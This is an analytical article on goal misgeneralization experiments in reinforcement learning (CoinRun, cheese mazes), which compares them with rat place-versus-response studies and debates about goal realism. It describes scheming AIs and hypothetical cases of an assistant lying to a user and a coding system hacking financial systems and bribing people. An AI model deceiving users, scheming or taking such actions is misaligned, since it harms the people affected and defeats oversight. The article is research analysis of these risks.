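# Do goal misgeneralization experiments show ends that persist across environments?

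## Competent agents that pursue the wrong thing, and the dispute over what this shows

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in an environment that differs from its training environment, but uses that competence for something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained a simulated mouse on many mazes with different walls. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to get there. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still found its way through the mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

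Reaching the corner may have been the mouse's *end* all along, meaning an outcome that its behavior is organized to bring about by whatever means the situation allows. A more modest description of the same run is that the mouse has a *habit*, a learned response to cues that runs without regard to what it brings about, and that the test mazes contain the cues that trigger it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI cite experiments like this one as early evidence that training can produce wrong goals. How strong this evidence is depends a good deal on which description is right.

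### How the agents learn

The mouse was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. In CoinRun, a platform game from the same set of experiments, the agent receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. Formally, the reward is a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the next state. The agent's *policy* is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. In these experiments, the policy is a neural network that takes a picture of the game as input and uses a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, to select an action. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to reset. Over many episodes, training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

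Many reinforcement-learning networks have two outputs, an *actor* that chooses the actions and a *critic* that supplies the expectation. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation, and the training procedure uses that estimate to judge what the actor did. In the networks of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image, then split into separate outputs. Only the actor moves the mouse, so a high estimate from the critic when the mouse is in the corner would not by itself show that the actor uses that estimate to choose its actions.

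The network that controls the mouse does not receive the reward as an input, so a mouse that walks past the cheese in a test maze gets no sign that it has missed anything. The network also has no memory, since it sees one frame at a time and lacks the recurrent parts that would carry information from one step to the next. Anything the mouse carries over from the training mazes to the test mazes, including any goal, must therefore be in its weights.

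The mazes are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates each layout from random numbers. The usual training run in these experiments covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. With too little variety, a network tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail as soon as anything changes, so the agent is not competent in a new level. Langosco and colleagues therefore list variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. They also require a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies reward in training but may not do so later. The maze experiment meets both conditions because the walls varied while the cheese stayed in the same position. Moving the cheese is a *distribution shift*, a difference between training and testing situations.

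*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes the problem in a way that applies to any learning system. Two settings of a system's weights can give functions that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" are two such functions. Their training scores don't distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the leanings of the learning method (its *inductive biases*) and on accidents such as the random starting values of the weights. The reward was correct throughout, unlike in *specification gaming*, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to do it.

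### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They call the reward used in training the *intended objective* and the one the agent appears to optimize the *behavioral objective*. They also give a probabilistic definition, based on whether the observed behavior is more likely to come from an agent with some goal than from a mechanism without one.

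Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the test setting, the system must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, and its behavior must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other goal. Behavior is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing a certain task well. A system is capable of a task if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with training from scratch, though they call this definition of capability provisional.

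The capability condition changes how some failures are classified. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained on a coin in a fixed place might not recognize the coin elsewhere. If its perception were so poor that no quick tuning could repair it, their definition could still count this as goal misgeneralization, since reward is low and the behavior looks directed. Shah and colleagues would call it a *capability failure*. As a clear example of such a failure, they flipped the view of an agent trained to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

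Neither definition concerns what goes on inside the network. Shah and colleagues write that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. They allow several goals to be consistent with the same behavior, and because they tie goals to a setting, they add that a system has no unique objective for its behavior to reveal. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behavior that looks like optimization. They grant that other objectives might explain what their agents did, but consider it enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists. They also distinguish their work from the study of *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself runs an optimization process, possibly for an objective of its own, and they state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address it.

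An example from Shah and colleagues shows how broad their behavioral definition of goal misgeneralization is. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues list the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The behavior fits that goal, but it fits at least as well with the model having picked up a pattern from ten examples that all began with a question. Their definition doesn't favor either explanation. That isn't a flaw, because they designed it to identify a kind of failure, but it means a case can clearly meet the definition and still leave open whether the system has an end.

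### Why the reading matters

Both groups study the phenomenon because they think it could be more dangerous than plain incompetence. An agent that breaks down can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

How far this extends depends on whether the behavior is read as a habit or as the pursuit of an outcome. In the milder of two hypothetical cases from Shah and colleagues, an AI assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life, which then meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant proposes a restaurant anyway. A habit could explain that. But the assistant then falsely tells Alice that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, so that she will agree to go. A habit of booking tables does not explain this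 new means to the old outcome.

In the other, more extreme case, a future programming system has learned the goal of getting humans to click "merge" on its code. For a long time the best way to do this is to write useful code, but when it becomes able to, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. The story depends on the system having an end, because a system with only a habit of writing mergeable code would, in strange circumstances, write odd or useless code rather than bribe people.

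The experiments with mice and coins bear on a larger argument. If they show ends that survive a change of environment, they are small examples of the danger. They still give reason to worry about reliability if they show only habits, but the inference from them to the hacker then needs other support.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Some critics doubt that the stronger reading describes anything real. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute an argument that training will probably produce *scheming* AIs, which behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. The argument is that many goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few specific ones would make it behave well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would "prove" that neural networks never generalize, since far more functions fit the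 training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed. Networks do generalize, so counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely must be a bad way to predict what training produces.

A defender might answer that counting is legitimate for goals in particular, because goals are fundamental and behavior follows from them. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism* and reject it. The opposing view, *goal reductionism*, holds that attributing goals to a system is only a way of categorizing patterns in its behavior. On this view, training produces a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum them up as a goal.

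They give several reasons, one of which is efficiency. Realism suggests a network with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that would work equally well for any goal in the slot. Such an engine would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it was needed for another, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for a particular task. They say that in practice, training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

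They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not be the goal of its behavior. They imagine a hospital planner that gets N operation plans from a language model, has a classifier estimate the odds that each leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think increasing N would produce plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the surgical room forever and never operate, rather than cunning schemes to avoid lawsuits. They concede in a note that a real inner optimizer is very unlikely to be this simple, but they expect the same dynamic in it.

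Belrose and Pope's last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is snapping at a fly or at a small black dot. Where nearly all black dots are flies, natural selection cannot favor targeting one over the other. Fodor took this to be a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that there is no precise inner goal for selection to settle. The training mazes are a close parallel, with cheese and corner in place of flies and dots. On their view, it would be a mistake to ask which of the two the mouse was really after during training, beyond how it behaves in various situations.

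The question of the moved cheese still has content on this view. In a note, they accept that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario, and a test maze is such a scenario. They also list as an open question which learned patterns gain influence when a system leaves its training distribution. A reductionist of this kind can distinguish a mouse that would seek the corner by any route from one that only follows familiar cues, because the two behave differently across situations. Reductionism rules out only a further fact behind that difference.

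A reader commenting on the essay cites CoinRun as evidence against the counting argument. The agent learned to run right, past the coin. The reader says that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless stranger policies would also have fitted those levels. "Fixed" slightly overstates the result, since Langosco and colleagues report a great improvement at 2 percent and more with further randomization. The result is a fair point about what training selects, but it does not show whether the agent has an end or a habit, because an agent with only a tendency to walk up to coins would also collect them.

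Belrose has since described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative". Anyone who already rejects the counting argument can ignore it. The attack on realism rules out one defense of the counting argument, but the case against scheming does not depend on it.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Belrose and Pope attack the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, but Carlsmith also questions the picture of a goal slot in that report. In a section titled *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he calls a system cleanly goal-directed if its workings divide into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In a messy system, goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in its own circumstances, and it is hard to separate the goals from the skills or beliefs. He thinks it is very much an open question how well the clean picture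 will fit real networks.

He connects this with a spectrum of brittleness. At one end are "sphex-ish" systems, named after a wasp known for its rigid routine. They seem to pursue a goal, but their behavior stops promoting it when the inputs change a little. At the other end are systems that adjust to new circumstances and keep promoting the goal. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, because a person can reason through an entirely new task but can also reach for a cookie without having decided to.

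A messy system, one without a separate slot for its goals, might still adapt its means to an outcome quite well, though the dispute over goal realism tends to link the two. The argument that a separate slot would be inefficient is therefore much weaker evidence against this kind of adaptation than against the slot itself. People are messy in this sense, and Carlsmith notes that they still seek power. But he thinks scheming may require more, because a schemer's good behavior has to depend on a calculation that it will serve the schemer's goals, and the schemer must be ready to stop behaving well when that calculation changes.

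Carlsmith also describes how a skeptic could say that a trained network reliably gets high reward on its training distribution, and that "It's a policy", without predicting that its behavior elsewhere will point in any coherent direction. He does not refute this view, but for his report he assumes that systems will generalize competently in line with the goals he attributes to them, so that gold-coin-seekers will go for the gold coins. He names confusion about goal-directedness as one of his top candidates for how the whole discussion of alignment might be misguided.

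Carlsmith replies to reductionism in a comment on the essay. He writes that he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and that he has a representation of this goal and of how the flight achieves it. That representation helps explain the purchase, and a theory on which goals only summarize behavior risks leaving it out. This is probably the best short argument that goals are real. It doesn't require a slot or perfectly precise content, but it does require a representation of an outcome that guides the choice of means, and we can't infer one from the mouse's arrival in the corner. Carlsmith also grants that if AI systems turn out to be goal-directed only in a thin, deflationary sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis.

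### From small agents to forecasts

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use goal misgeneralization experiments in the case for serious risk from AI. Their example is another game from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. The agent was trained where chests outnumbered keys, and it kept collecting keys in environments where most of them were useless. Ngo and colleagues describe this as competent goal-directed behavior.

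The paper uses a different sort of agent to explain why it matters whether a goal or a capability has failed. This agent plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will lead to, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and one that predicts the reward there, p(rₜ | sₜ). Improving the first model would normally reduce incompetent failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more skillfully toward the wrong thing. The point is sound for agents built this way. The key-collecting agent has no such separate models, and it is in doubt whether its single network does anything comparable.

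Ngo and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They say a policy plans toward an *internally-represented goal* if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They call it an important open question how far existing networks trained without explicit planning do this. They cite signs that the components of such planning can occur, including networks that learned to predict the results of actions without being trained to. They say their argument doesn't require a firm stance on present systems, only that such goals will become much more extensive over time. They expect this because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks, so developers will favor networks that can plan, and training will push in the same direction. They also use the small experiments as examples of how a spurious correlation between reward and some feature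 of the environment can lead to the wrong goal.

The argument therefore depends mostly on a forecast about training, and Belrose and Pope's efficiency argument counts against that forecast. They argue that a network can save resources by specializing instead of building general machinery. Carlsmith thinks both pressures are real. Having to adapt to many different environments favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while having to act quickly and efficiently in a limited range favors local heuristics. Mazes that differ only in their walls, with the cheese always in one corner, are a limited range. The forecast of Ngo and colleagues is therefore compatible with the mouse having learned a habit, and it would be more surprising to find that the mouse had an end.

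## How a persisting end would differ from a transferred habit

To find out whether the mouse had an end, an experimenter needs a situation where an end and a habit would lead to different behavior. Moving the cheese isn't enough, since either an end or a habit could take the mouse to the upper right corner. Psychologists had the same problem with real rats in the 1940s, and much of what they worked out applies to trained networks.

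### Four explanations of the same run

In CoinRun training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right edge of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the edge. At least four hypotheses fit this behavior.

The simplest explanation is a fixed action tendency, in which the agent has learned to move right and does so wherever it is. It also jumps over obstacles and enemies, but each jump may be another response triggered by whatever is just ahead. The network would not have to represent the edge of the level.

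The agent may instead be responding to something it sees. *Cue approach* is the tendency to move toward a certain visible feature, which in CoinRun could be the wall. Langosco and colleagues mention reaching a tall, left-facing wall as another objective that would explain the run. More loosely, the agent may have learned to respond to the visible layout, so that each familiar arrangement of floor and platforms triggers the move that used to work there. An agent drawn to the wall is more adaptable than one that only moves right, because it would turn around if the wall were behind it. But it would still get stuck if the only route to the wall first led away from it.

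An agent whose end is to reach the edge would take that route. It would choose moves because of where they lead, so it could use moves it rarely needed in training.

The agent may also have the end its designers intended, to get the coin, but fail to recognize the coin. Training never required it to recognize coins anywhere except beside a wall, so it may have learned to recognize them only there. Better perception would then correct its behavior without changing what it pursues.

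These hypotheses can also be true together. For example, a network could move right by default and turn toward a coin only when the coin is very close.

### A corridor of fifteen cells

A made-up example shows which tests can separate these hypotheses. A corridor has cells numbered 1 to 15 from left to right. In training, the agent starts in cell 1, the coin is in cell 9 and a solid wall fills cell 10. All three tests move the coin to cell 5. Test A changes nothing else. Test B also lets the agent walk through the wall, which stays visible. Test C keeps the changes in Test B and starts the agent in cell 12.

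Touching the coin doesn't end a run, so what matters is where the agent comes to rest. "Go to the wall" means going to the nearest cell beside the wall and staying there.

| Rule | Training | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 9 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Go to the wall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Go to the coin | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In test A, "move right" and "go to the wall" take the agent along the same path to cell 9. Under one rule it stays there because the wall blocks it, and under the other because it has arrived. Both rules give the observed path a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule,

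P(move right | path) / P(go to the wall | path) = P(move right) / P(go to the wall).

Test A can count against "go to the coin", but it cannot separate the other two explanations. The odds between those two stay the same however many times the test is repeated.

Test B can tell an agent that moves right from one that goes to the wall, because the wall no longer stops the agent. An agent that moves right continues to cell 15, much as the CoinRun agent kept going when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. One that goes to the wall has to stop there by itself.

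An agent that stops at cell 9 in test B could still be following a mechanical rule, "move right until a wall is directly ahead". Test C starts the agent at cell 12, with the wall behind it. An agent following the rule would continue to cell 15, while an agent trying to reach the wall would turn left and stop at cell 11. An agent that had learned the location and ignored the wall would walk back through the wall to cell 9.

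None of the three tests separates cue approach from an end, because in a straight corridor an agent drawn by the sight of the wall goes the same way as one that pursues the wall by any available means. A detour would help separate them. Suppose a pane of glass blocks the corridor at cell 7, and a side passage around it begins at cell 3. An agent drawn by the sight of the wall would press against the glass, while an agent with an end could go back to cell 3. If training had contained no such detours, success would be good evidence for an end. Failure would be weaker evidence against one, since the agent might have the end but lack the skill to find the passage.

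An agent that recognizes coins only beside walls is also hard to detect, because in every test it behaves like an agent that simply goes to the wall. One could train its perception separately by having the network report where the coins are in pictures, without rewarding it for reaching them. If the agent then went to cell 5, it had probably failed earlier because it didn't recognize the coin there. The other hypotheses give little reason to expect this change.

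### Place and response in rats

The American psychologists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull disagreed about much the same alternatives. Hull explained learned behavior by links between stimuli and responses. Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what, and act on the resulting expectations. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts that Tolman and his colleagues Ritchie and Kalish listed three things a rat might learn if it always finds food in the same part of a maze. It might learn to follow paths with certain visible marks, to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place where the food is.

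In 1946 Tolman's group tested whether rats more easily learn to repeat a turn or to head for a place, using a cross-shaped maze. Every rat started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm. For one group of rats, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. For the other group the food stayed in one arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats with a fixed food location reached ten errorless trials in a row, but only three of the eight rats with a fixed turn did so within 72 trials. Tolman's group concluded that heading for the goal is the simpler disposition.

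This comparison shows what rats learn easily when a task requires it. The training tasks in CoinRun and the cheese mazes could be solved in several ways, so a closer parallel is a maze where the start and the food both stay fixed, which a rat can solve by learning either a turn or a place. Blodgett and McCutchan introduced this design in 1948, with a reflective disc as the only landmark. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats made the same turn as before. Goodman points out that a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run toward it, so even the opposite result would not have ruled out a simple response to a cue.

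Critics raised the same doubt about another of Tolman's experiments. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested whether rats that had learned a roundabout path would take a more direct one, and 36 percent chose the runway that led straight toward the food. But the only light came from a bulb behind the food box, and the critics argued that the rats had simply run toward the light.

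Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and tested the rat by starting it from the opposite arm, the kind of change made in test C. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats with four trials a day and gave them this test on days 8 and 16. On day 8, rats that had received only a saline injection went to the place where the food had been. On day 16, they made the same turn as in training, which now took them to the wrong arm.

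Other rats received the anesthetic lidocaine, which temporarily inactivates brain tissue, in either the caudate nucleus or the hippocampus. Rats with an inactive caudate nucleus went to where the food had been on both days. Rats with an inactive hippocampus showed no preference on day 8 and made the turn they had learned on day 16. Packard and McGaugh conclude that the rats kept an intact representation of the place after they had stopped acting on it.

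If a network can likewise contain both kinds of learning, a test in which it follows a habit doesn't show that it has learned nothing else. The result may also depend on when in training the test takes place, but the rat experiments give no firm basis for predicting in which direction. Goodman cites water-maze experiments in which rats first repeated a turn and only later headed for the place. Rich visual surroundings favored learning the place, and bare ones favored learning the turn. By 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues the maze provides and are by nature neither place learners nor response learners.

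Tolman's maze also confounded place with direction, which matters for "move right". Rats that went to the same arm from opposite starts left the junction in the same compass direction each time, as Blodgett and two colleagues pointed out in 1949. They moved a maze around the room to test turn, direction and place separately, and the rats that could rely only on place made the most errors.

Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, found something similar in a task widely used to measure place learning. A rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. It starts from several points, so it can't rely on a fixed series of movements. In four tests spread over 240 training trials, the researchers removed the platform and shifted the pool by 75 centimeters, half its width. In every test, all eight rats in the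 shifted pool first swam to where the platform would have been relative to the pool, rather than to its old location in the room. When the researchers filled the pool to the brim, which made the wall much less prominent, rats modestly preferred the old location in the room.

These rats were still flexible, since they started the tests from points they had not started from in training, but the experiment casts doubt on the usual description of where they were going. The same caution applies to the mouse. "Go to the upper right corner" and "go up and right until you can go no further" are different rules, and a maze that always has the same outer boundary will seldom show which one the mouse is following.

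The rat experiments also include a likely case of failed recognition. Whyte describes work by Skinner and colleagues in which most rats could not learn to find food at a fixed place when the maze shifted sideways between trials. The experimenters suspected that the two starting points looked too similar for the rats to notice the change. When they rotated the maze instead, which changed the view, rats learned to go to a fixed place as quickly as they learned to make a fixed turn or head in a fixed direction. Whyte found the same contrast in a water maze. Someone who saw only the sideways shifts could easily have concluded that rats don't learn places.

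### Making the outcome worthless

A rat that can reach a place from any side may still go there even when it has no use for what it finds. A *devaluation test* checks for this by making an outcome worthless and observing whether the behavior that used to produce it stops. Adams and Dickinson reported the classic experiments in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981).

Adams and Dickinson first trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then they paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it no longer produced pellets. If it had, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, a rat could cut back only by combining two things it already knew, that the lever produces pellets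 and that the pellets are bad. The rats did press less. They had also been eating another food that did not depend on the lever, so the experiment could separate the effect of spoiling the pellets from any general effect of illness.

A rat acting purely from habit would have pressed as before, because neither the lever nor its link to the response had changed. Devaluation therefore tests whether behavior depends on the value of its outcome. The mazes with moved starts test whether an animal can vary its route, and an animal could pass either test while failing the other.

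However, continued pressing has more than one explanation. Experimenters trained some hungry rats to press for food, then tested them when they weren't hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already had a chance to eat that food when they weren't hungry. The others may have been working for the food, but they had not yet learned that it was now worth less to them. If an animal has instead come to value pressing for its own sake, spoiling the pellets wouldn't remove its reason to press.

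Both problems are worse with the trained agents. Their weights stay fixed during a test, so they can't learn that an outcome has lost its value, and an experimenter can't devalue the outcome by making them ill. The experimenter can instead build a level in which some object no longer leads to reward, such as the surplus keys in the game of keys and chests. But the agent must be able to tell from the picture that the object is now useless. If it can't, its continued pursuit of the object doesn't show whether its behavior depends on what the object is good for.

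### Plasticity and persistence

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes a mid-twentieth-century philosophical tradition that distinguished goal-directed systems from others by two features of their behavior. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It has *persistence* if it stays on course by compensating, within a certain range, for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon shows both when it reaches its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight as the prey moves.

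On this theory, goal-directedness is just such behavior and the mechanism that produces it. The designer's intentions don't determine what the goal is. Tugby cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even if its designer didn't intend it to. Goal misgeneralization raises the possibility that trained agents could also have goals their designers didn't intend.

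In the corridor, tests B and C come close to checking these two features. For an agent that goes to the wall, making the wall passable is a disturbance, because the wall used to hold the agent in place. Starting at cell 12 tests plasticity. But an agent that only moves right also does rather well by these criteria if the outcome is reaching cell 15. It gets there from cells 1 and 12, and it walks forward again if pushed back three cells. The criteria become demanding only when some disturbances require a different kind of action, such as going left first. Evidence for an end is therefore always relative to the range of disturbances tested, and an experiment that reports none beyond those in training provides little evidence.

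Tugby is mainly concerned with systems that never reach their goal. He takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a hole and no mouse comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways to define a goal by conditionals, such as "the cat would have pursued a mouse if one had appeared", either meet counterexamples or become empty. He therefore explores the realist view that goal-directedness is a disposition, a real property of the system that does not reduce to a list of conditionals.

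An experimenter can use the conditionals as evidence without settling that question. Scheffler's difficulty does apply to the agent that seeks coins but can't recognize them, because it repeatedly fails to reach its goal and its path fits other goals equally well. The best available response is to test the agent with a coin it can recognize, just as one would put a mouse in front of the cat instead of only watching it.

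### What lasts from one episode to the next

For the philosophers, persistence means continuing a single pursuit despite disturbances. In discussions of trained networks, the word usually refers to what lasts from one environment to another, and people use it for three different things.

In the weakest sense of persistence, the same weights act in every episode. This is true of any trained network that someone runs repeatedly without further training, whether it has learned an end, a habit or nothing useful. The mouse has the same weights in the training mazes and the test maze under all four hypotheses, so this is no evidence about ends.

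An end persists in a more interesting sense if the agent seeks it in each new environment. A mouse with such a recurring end would try to reach the upper right corner of whatever maze it was in, and would find new means when the old ones failed. Detours and changed starting points can test for this. The end recurs because the same weights produce it each time, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier mazes or expect later ones.

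In the strongest sense, a persisting end is one whose object lies beyond the current episode. An agent with such an end might want there to be coins in later corridors, and might give up a coin now to bring that about. An agent can seek the same thing in every episode without having an end of this kind. Similarly, a commuter who wants a seat on every train she boards may not care, during today's ride, whether she gets one tomorrow.

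Let xₖ be the outcome of episode k and u(xₖ) its value to the agent. An agent with a recurring end chooses its actions in episode k to maximize the expected value of u(xₖ). An agent that also cares about later episodes maximizes the expected value of u(xₖ) + u(xₖ₊₁) + u(xₖ₊₂) + …. If the environment resets completely and the weights stay fixed, nothing the agent does in episode k affects the later terms, so the two agents have the same best action in every situation.

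An experiment could separate a recurring end from a persisting one only if something carried over from one corridor to the next. Suppose a lever in cell 3 removes the coin from the present corridor and puts two coins in the next one. An agent with only a recurring end for coins would leave the lever alone, while an agent that cared equally about later corridors would pull it. Both agents would need to understand what the lever does, and they would have had no chance to learn this unless they had encountered such a lever in training.

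Scheming depends on ends of this strongest kind, because its benefits come after training. An agent in training can affect that later period because its actions influence how its weights change. A mouse in a test maze can't affect anything after the reset, so its behavior there can't show whether it cares about what happens then, no matter how many mazes it crosses or how ingenious its routes to the corner are.

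## Experiments that move the reward

The first goal misgeneralization experiments trained agents with the reward in one place and tested them with it somewhere else. Like test A in the corridor, this change on its own can show that an agent isn't pursuing the coin, but not what it is doing instead. Researchers have since varied other things, including the wall at the end of the level, the area where the reward appears and the mix of training levels. The results differ between the platform game and the mazes.

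### CoinRun with the coin moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

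Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training. In the test where their agent ran past the coin, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, but kept the start on the left and the same kinds of obstacles.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have had a small effect, although in training the coin had always been at the right end. A weak form of cue approach, added to a default of running right, would explain this.

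This small effect may not be general. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory within an episode, and about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They conclude that the agent collected coins only by running into them on its way to the end.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for as long as Langosco and colleagues had and on as many levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that chose at random between running right and jumping right. A gap of 3.6 points over so many levels is unlikely to be chance, but it may have nothing to do with the coin. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and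 lava, so it would get further and run into more coins. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it doesn't involve comparing a skilled agent with an unskilled one.

They also show a level in which the agent jumps up and down against the right wall forever while the coin is in plain view behind the agent. They chose this one level as an illustration, but the behavior is hard to reconcile with an agent that wants the coin and recognizes it.

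The agent might not recognize the coin when it has been moved. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) examined a CoinRun network that another group had published. This network also ran past moved coins to the end of the level. One of its internal features seemed to detect coins in ordinary levels, but no feature seemed to detect a moved coin independently of its surroundings. They call these results somewhat inconclusive. In a comment, Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis of the network, adds that its training levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the test changed more than the coin's position. The findings give some support to the idea that the agent fails to recognize moved coins, but they don't establish it.

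Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to present a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The method produces several candidate rewards that all fit the training levels, and a person picks the right one by comparing two images. The researchers trained their agent for 100,000 more steps on the test levels, using the candidate that favored the coin. The agent then turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, and its success rate rose to 71.70 percent. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, so the standard agent probably had the capability, in Shah and colleagues' sense, to collect moved coins.

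### Moving a few of the training coins

Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of the training levels, which would be 2,000 of the usual 100,000. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that this cut the agents' misses to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of such levels increased. He guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but had not become good at anything more complicated.

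Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be, rather than how often it moved. When they spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent later collected coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin in the first four fifths during training, so it must have learned something about coins that did not depend on their position.

Instead of the right goal, these agents may have learned a simpler rule that would do almost as well: run right, and go to the coin when it is near. An agent that runs from the left end to the right end passes close to most coins wherever they are, so it doesn't need to plan a route to a distant coin. The mazes test this rule better, because a mouse on its way to one corner may never come near the cheese.

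### The actor and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues separated "move right" from "go to the wall" by examining the critic and then changing the wall.

The critic estimated future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

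An accurate critic could easily end up like this. The training procedure discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so an agent certain to touch the coin in n steps has a value of

V = 10 × 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 6.1 at 500 steps and 9.0 at 100 steps. The risk of dying on the way reduces the early values further. In every training level the coin was next to the end wall, so the wall predicted the reward just as well as the coin did. A critic that attends only to the wall would have made no mistakes in training, and its estimates give no reason to think that it "prefers" walls.

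Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. If the actor were trying to reach the situations that the critic values most, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In the run they illustrate, the critic's estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent kept going. If the 114 cases were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the true stopping rate would be about 2.6 percent.

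The way the actor learns may explain the mismatch. In its simplest form, the quantity that tells the actor how good an action was is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the action, γ is the discount factor, and s and s′ are the situations before and after it. When A is positive, training makes the action more likely. To the left of the wall, moving right generally leads to a situation with a higher value, so training keeps strengthening that move. The episode ends when the agent touches the coin, so the agent gets no practice at stopping by the wall and no experience of being beyond it. A critic with a peak at the wall can therefore train an actor that has learned only a direction.

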